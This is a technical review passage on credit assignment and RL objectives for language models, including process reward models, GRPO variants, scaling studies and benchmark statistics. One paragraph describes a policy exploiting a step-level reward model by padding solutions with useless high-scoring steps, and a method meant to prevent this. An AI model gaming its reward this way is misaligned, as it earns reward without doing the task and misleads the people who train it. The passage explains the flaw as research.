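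### Learned process rewards

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can assign credit to steps without sampling continuations during training. Its own training labels can come from people or from software that samples continuations. In the second case, the reward model learns to predict roughly what VinePPO measures.

Early evidence for step-level reward models came from choosing among finished solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models by having each choose the best of 500 solutions. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcomes at every amount of data. But choosing among solutions is a less demanding test of a reward model than reinforcement learning, because the policy that wrote the solutions does not adapt to the scores.

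During reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to exploit the scorer. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The sum is 2.8, and adding three safe but useless steps that each score 0.9 raises it to 5.5 without fixing the mistake in the third step. PURE, a 2025 method described in Zhang's survey of credit assignment, values a partial solution by the lowest score among its future steps instead of the sum of those scores. Adding the extra steps then doesn't help, because the lowest score is still 0.1. The policy can still exploit a scorer that gives a bad step a high score.

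The quantity that the model scores also matters. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that using any fixed policy's advantages as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. Using the expected reward after each step can lead to a worse policy. Suppose a correct solution has success rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 after its three steps, while a wrong one has a rate of 0.5 after each of its first five steps and 0 after the sixth. The rates add up to 2.0 for the correct solution and 2.5 for the wrong one, so using them as rewards favors the wrong solution. The advantages are the changes in success rate at each step. If both solutions started at 0.5, these add up to +0.5 for the correct solution and −0.5 for the wrong one, which ranks them correctly.

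*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) questions whether separate step rewards are necessary, because ordinary GRPO already contains a step-level signal. When several responses in a group share an opening, their advantages add up on the shared tokens, so the opening becomes more or less likely depending on how those responses scored. SPO-tree creates such overlaps deliberately. Long responses sampled independently may share only a few words, which would leave most of their steps with no other response to compare against.

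### From tokens to turns

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers up to July 2026, of which 56 propose a way to assign credit. It sorts them by the unit that receives credit:

| Unit | Example | Source of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Token | RED | a reward model's score, divided among the tokens |
| Segment | Segment Policy Optimization | sampled continuations |
| Step | PURE | a process reward model |
| Turn | AgentPRM | a critic that scores each turn |

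A turn is one complete message or action from the model, followed by a reply from a tool, a website or a user. The survey lists VinePPO among token-level methods, although VinePPO calculates one advantage for each reasoning step.

Of the 56 methods, 21 are for reasoning, 31 for agents or for both settings, and four for groups of agents. A software-engineering agent may take 20 to more than 100 turns and produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens before it receives a reward. Sampling continuations is much harder for agents because, to continue from turn 30, for example, the training software must restore the files, web pages and tools to their state at that turn. GiGPO, another turn-level method, avoids continuations by comparing turns from different attempts that happened to start in the same environment state.

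Even in reasoning tasks, feeding the same text back to a model may not exactly restore its internal state. Zhang therefore recommends repeating identical continuations to measure how much this alone makes the estimates vary.

### More credit or more responses

The computation spent on continuations could instead go toward generating more ordinary responses. Zhang asks which use of a fixed budget is better and finds that "No paper provides a systematic answer".

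In a simplified calculation, sampling more ordinary responses reduces noise more than spending the same compute on VinePPO's continuations. Suppose a prompt has a success rate of 0.5, each response has eight steps, and each step's log-probability gradient has the same typical length. With equal credit, every step has a weight of +0.5 or −0.5, so the squared weights add up to 2. The squared true step advantages add up, on average, to the reward variance of 0.25. Perfect step credit therefore reduces the noise as much as sampling eight times as many responses. VinePPO's continuations for each response take about as much compute as 32 responses, and they give imperfect credit.

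Longer solutions do not change this conclusion. With $n$ steps, perfect credit gives at most a factor-of-$n$ gain, while nine continuations at each inner boundary take as much generation as $4.5(n-1)$ full responses. Zhang expects finer credit to become more worthwhile as responses get longer, but this calculation suggests that estimating it will have to take less compute than generating continuations that training then discards.

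The calculation counts only sampled tokens, so it leaves out two advantages of continuations. First, the policy does not have to train on them, whereas each extra ordinary response also needs a training pass. Second, something other than noise may limit learning. If GRPO is overfitting to its training problems, as it did on GSM8K, more responses to the same problems may not help.

Segment credit did better than GRPO in the available experiments that matched training time. SPO-chain clearly outperformed GRPO on GSM8K, and SPO-tree outperformed it throughout training on MATH with the 2,000-token limit. However, SPO-tree used the mask and GRPO did not. Training GRPO with the mask for the same time would better test whether segment credit is worth the time it takes.

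A study of agents, *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes a more direct control. Its "Budget-Matched GRPO" does as much sampling as the new method, but uses additional ordinary attempts instead of continuations and assigns credit to whole responses, as GRPO does. Reasoning experiments need the same control and repeated runs. Of the 15 reasoning papers whose reporting Zhang checked in detail, only one repeated its training runs.

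### Outcome and process supervision in theory

VinePPO and Segment Policy Optimization learn only from final answers, as GRPO does. Process supervision adds information by grading the steps. Jia and colleagues ask how much more data a learner needs without those grades.

In their setting, each step has a hidden reward, and the learner sees only the total for each response. It chooses a step-reward function whose totals best match the observed ones, then uses that function to evaluate policies. For responses of $H$ steps, the error in a policy's estimated reward is at most proportional to

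$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which the evaluated policy reaches any state and action more often than the policy that produced the data.

The required data therefore grows with $H^3$ and $C$, and observing only totals adds no further exponential factor. This is surprising because errors in different steps could cancel in the total. The proof relies on different paths passing through the same state. If many beginnings and many endings meet there, errors in the beginnings cannot always cancel errors in the endings, so large errors show up in some totals.

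The theorem assumes a fixed dataset, good coverage and a true reward function among the candidates. Coverage is the main difficulty for language models, because each state contains all the text so far and different beginnings therefore never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ essentially becomes the coverage coefficient for whole responses, which is the largest full-sequence ratio and can grow exponentially with length. This removes most of the theorem's main benefit, which is avoiding such factors.

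Even where the theorem helps, process supervision could still save a lot of data, because the theorem ignores factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller gap of about $n/\ln n$ for training a verifier on chains of $n$ steps. Learning from outcomes would take about 6.7 times as many examples as process supervision for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The paper also reports a measured ratio of 6.7 for 20-step chains and describes its result as compatible with that of Jia and colleagues.

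Learning from outcomes can be harder when the learner must collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if a single data distribution can cover the states and actions that all candidate policies reach. But it describes a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes a number of samples exponential in the number of reward parameters $d$. With a reward for each step, known algorithms need only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy.

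These theorems concern how much information the rewards contain, and their algorithms differ a lot from GRPO. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between outcome and process supervision probably comes from the algorithms. Step credit could therefore help GRPO even if outcome rewards contain enough information, because GRPO may use that information inefficiently.

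## What comparisons between the methods show

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own method against others and chose the settings for all of them. Fewer come from researchers who did not invent any of the methods they tested, and only one of those comparisons is large.

### A scaling study of 400,000 GPU-hours

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared many design choices, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most tests, they trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 768 responses of up to about 14,000 tokens. Every 100 updates, they measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each.

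They then fitted a curve to each run instead of comparing single scores. If $R_C$ is the accuracy after an amount of compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start, the curve is

$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited compute, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the curve. For the final recipe, ScaleRL, the fit gave $A=0.61$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$ GPU-hours. By this formula, the model makes 97% of its possible gain in 16,000 GPU-hours.

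The curve separates how well a method eventually performs from how fast it gets there. A method can lead early and still have a lower ceiling. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%.

Three repeated runs of ScaleRL had ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so the researchers treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise. Few other studies of these methods measure how much results vary between runs.

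### DAPO, GSPO and CISPO in one system

The study compared three losses, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO. DAPO clips token ratios, with a higher upper limit than GRPO. GSPO clips whole responses, and CISPO caps token weights but keeps every token's gradient. In short runs from a common baseline, GSPO and CISPO had much higher fitted ceilings than DAPO. CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training.

The gap between DAPO and CISPO disappeared in a later test. Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL, which combines CISPO with other improvements, for 16,000 GPU-hours, once as designed and once with DAPO's loss. The two ceilings were equal within the margin of error. CISPO was faster, with a steepness of 2.01 compared with DAPO's 1.77. If both runs had a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours, CISPO would have made 80% of its possible gain after 5,000 GPU-hours and DAPO 77%. Even this difference is uncertain,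 because refitting the curve to different stretches of the longest run's data gave a steepness from 1.56 to 1.70.

One reason for the change may be that the first test extrapolated ceilings from short runs. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses hit the length limit.

Another possible explanation is numerical precision. ScaleRL computes the model's output layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch between generation and training software. This change alone raised the baseline's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the final recipe. Khatri and colleagues say it helps losses like GRPO and DAPO most. CISPO and higher precision may therefore solve much the same problem, so a system that already has one may gain little from adding the other.

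The three losses also differed in how much their settings mattered:

| Loss | What the setting limits | Result of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | how far a token ratio can rise before clipping | the ceiling itself rises and then falls |
| CISPO | the weight of a token | no significant difference between caps of 4, 5 and 8 |
| GSPO | the length-normalised ratio of a response | the original range of about 0.0003 worked poorly; 0.004 and 0.005 gave similar results |

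GSPO probably needed a wider range here because the ratio included engine mismatch, which can push a long response outside the original range before the first update. The data could also be up to eight updates old, compared with three in the original GSPO experiments.

GSPO was also less stable than its inventors' results suggest. Several runs diverged midway through training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug and found none. The wider clipping range might contribute to the divergence, since it discards fewer of the responses that have drifted furthest. They did not try GSPO in the final recipe, so the best performance it could reach there is unknown.

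In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) credits GSPO with stopping the collapse that token ratios cause in mixture-of-experts models. But the failures on Scout show that a sequence ratio does not guarantee stability on these models.

Other choices changed the ceiling more than the final swap between DAPO and CISPO did. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and allowing responses of 32,000 tokens raised it by the same amount. Scout reached a ceiling of 0.710. Researchers who change the loss and the batch size together could easily credit the loss with a gain that came from the larger batch.

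### Smaller comparisons

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the arithmetic game Countdown and tested it on four general benchmarks. DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces groups whose responses all receive the same reward. Lian left it out of the DAPO run because it added over 25% to the time per step without improving accuracy.

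| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| BBH | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

PPO and GRPO score too close together on GSM8K to rank, because the benchmark has 1,319 test problems and each score therefore has a standard error of about 1.4 points. DAPO's 1.8-point lead on MMLU-Pro is less likely to be due to the choice of questions, because that benchmark has about 12,000. But Lian reports no repeated training runs, so the lead could be due to variation between runs.

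The comparison also doesn't test the unit of the importance ratio, since all three methods use token ratios. Lian's terms "token-level" for DAPO and "sample-level" for GRPO refer to how each method averages the loss. DAPO gives every token equal weight, and its responses were longer. It also has a higher clipping limit and no drift penalty, so the averaging may not explain its scores.

A second comparison on Countdown also found PPO and GRPO nearly equal. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a study of conversational patterns in reasoning, included a supplementary test in which a 3-billion-parameter model was trained for 250 steps with each method. The final rewards were 0.567 for PPO and 0.575 for GRPO. Countdown solutions are short, so these results do not show whether a critic helps when a response has thousands of tokens.

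*TIER* (2026), a study of reward design, compared optimisers as a side experiment. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to combine tools with each of GRPO, DAPO and a version of GRPO that normalises advantages over the whole batch. DAPO reached a reward of about 0.9 by step 100, while GRPO's reward plateaued for longer before jumping. All three eventually reached high training rewards. This resembles the result from the final ScaleRL recipe, where changing the loss affected the speed of training more than the performance it reached.

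*CorrGRPO* (2026) compares DAPO and CISPO on four programming benchmarks, where they averaged 50.7% and 50.3%. DAPO's lead depends on HumanEval, where it solved eight more of the 164 problems than CISPO. On the other three, CISPO averaged higher, 41.5% to 40.3%.

### What developers of open models use

Developers of large open-weight models have not settled on one objective. Qwen trained Qwen3 with GSPO but returned to token-level ratios in its later experiments. MiniMax uses CISPO. According to the DeepSeek-V4 model card, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with GRPO and then distilled them into a single model.

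The report on Zhipu AI's model *GLM-5* (2026) describes training agents for coding and search while generation continues on separate machines. The training method clips token ratios computed directly against the generation software's probabilities, which avoids storing older versions of the model to recompute those probabilities.

Kimi, the model family from Moonshot AI, represents a different approach. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses "Kimi-style" objectives, which minimise a squared error of the form

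$$\Big(R-b-\frac1\eta\log\rho_{1:T}\Big)^2,$$

where $b$ is a baseline, $\eta$ sets the size of the update and $\rho_{1:T}$ is the full sequence ratio. Training tries to make the change in a response's log-probability proportional to its reward above the baseline. The objective treats the response as one unit, but it uses the logarithm of the ratio as something to fit and not as a weight. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so it avoids the extreme values that make the product unusable as a weight. The cost is a bias whenever the baseline differs from its ideal value.

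Outside these companies, both token-level and sequence-level ratios are still used. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a project on AI peer review, uses GSPO because of GRPO's reported instability on mixture-of-experts models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another mixture-of-experts model, trained using GRPO with token-level ratios and equal weight for every token.

Developers agree more on the need to handle engine mismatch. Mellum2 uses IcePop, which drops a token if the ratio of its training probability to its generation probability falls outside a set range, and then uses ordinary PPO clipping to handle staleness. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) lists several other systems that correct for mismatch or old data. Some, such as LlamaRL and AReaL, cap extreme ratios, and others, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, discard tokens or responses. Developers increasingly agree on what makes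 training unstable, but their objectives still differ.

### Why papers disagree

Methods run with the same settings may not be equally well tuned. *CLIPO* (2026) reran GRPO, GSPO, DAPO and GMPO with the same data, learning rate and batch size, and took GSPO's clipping range from the original GSPO paper. *SAEPO* (2026) copied the same range. Khatri and colleagues found that this range worked poorly in their system, so a low GSPO score under it may be due more to the range than to the method.

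Clipping ranges also differ in scale between methods. An upper limit of 0.26 in DAPO lets the probability of one token rise by 26% before clipping. An upper limit of 0.005 in GSPO applies to the average over a response, so a 10,000-token response can become about $e^{50}$ times as likely before GSPO clips it. CISPO's cap of 5 never removes a token's gradient. A comparison could instead match the share of data each method discards, or tune each range separately with the same amount of compute.

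The amount of data reuse can also change how far one method leads another. The choice of ratio makes no difference at the first update unless there is engine mismatch. In the MinPRO experiments, GRPO trailed by 1.5 points on nearly fresh data and by 13 points on data 32 to 47 updates old. A study with one update per batch and a study with 16 can therefore reach different but correct conclusions about the same two methods.

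A short run can end before training collapses. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced R3, the version of Routing Replay that reuses the generation software's expert choices, and reported benefits that Zheng and colleagues could not reproduce in on-policy training. Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons. The R3 study ran for at most 180 steps, and its generation software used 16-bit numbers, while theirs used 8-bit numbers and so had a larger mismatch. In the VeXact experiments, the run with ordinary software began to fail only after step 280, so a 180-step test would not have shown the failure.

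Test settings can affect scores more than the training method does. In Lian's tests on 500 MATH problems, one small reasoning model scored 52.2% when responses were limited to 2,500 tokens and 73.4% when the limit was 16,000. A method that only shortens responses could gain many points under the lower limit and almost none under the higher one. SPO-tree's gains followed a similar pattern.

Reporting the best checkpoint adds a further bias. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays constant over 20 checkpoints, and random variation between attempts gives each score a standard error of 1.3 points, which is typical for 30 problems with 32 attempts each. The highest of the 20 scores will then be about 2.5 points above the true accuracy on average. This practice also favours unstable methods, because a run that peaks and then collapses keeps its peak score. Final scores depend on when the researchers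 stopped training. The ScaleRL study avoids much of this difficulty by fitting curves to the whole run after an initial phase.

### What a 30-problem contest can measure

AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each. We can think of these problems as a sample from all the problems that the contest might have set. If a model can reliably solve half of such problems and never solves the rest, the standard error of its score is

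$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx0.091,$$

or about 9 points. A 95% interval around a score of 50% runs from roughly 32% to 68%. Giving the model 32 attempts at each problem does not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of problems. It would be smaller if the model solved many problems only some of the time. With success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be about 5 points.

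If two methods each had a standard error of 9.1 points and took different sets of 30 problems, the standard error of the difference between them would be $9.1\times\sqrt2\approx12.9$ points. Testing both on the same problems reduces it, because an unusually easy set raises both scores. For $n$ problems, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one method's results across problems, assumed equal for both, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' results. The more the methods succeed and fail on the same problems, the more of the uncertainty cancels.

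Suppose methods A and B each attempt 30 problems once. Both solve 13 and both fail on another 13, while A alone solves three and B alone solves one. A leads by 16 to 14, or 6.7 points. The correlation between their results is 0.74, and accounting for it reduces the standard error of the difference from 12.9 points to 6.6. The lead is still only about one standard error, because the methods differ on only four problems. With the same correlation and one attempt per problem, a lead of 2 points would equal two standard errors only with about 1,300 problems. Readers can make this calculation only if a paper reports results for each problem, not just an average for each method.

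Small tests can also rank models incorrectly. Verma describes an evaluation in which the order of the models changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

Using the same problems does not reduce variation between training runs. Two runs of one method with different random seeds can end at different accuracies, and a larger test measures that difference more precisely without shrinking it. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) ran each experiment with two seeds, which is better than one but still gives a very poor estimate of the variation. If results are normally distributed, a 95% interval for a method's average extends 12.7 standard errors on either side with two runs, 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five.
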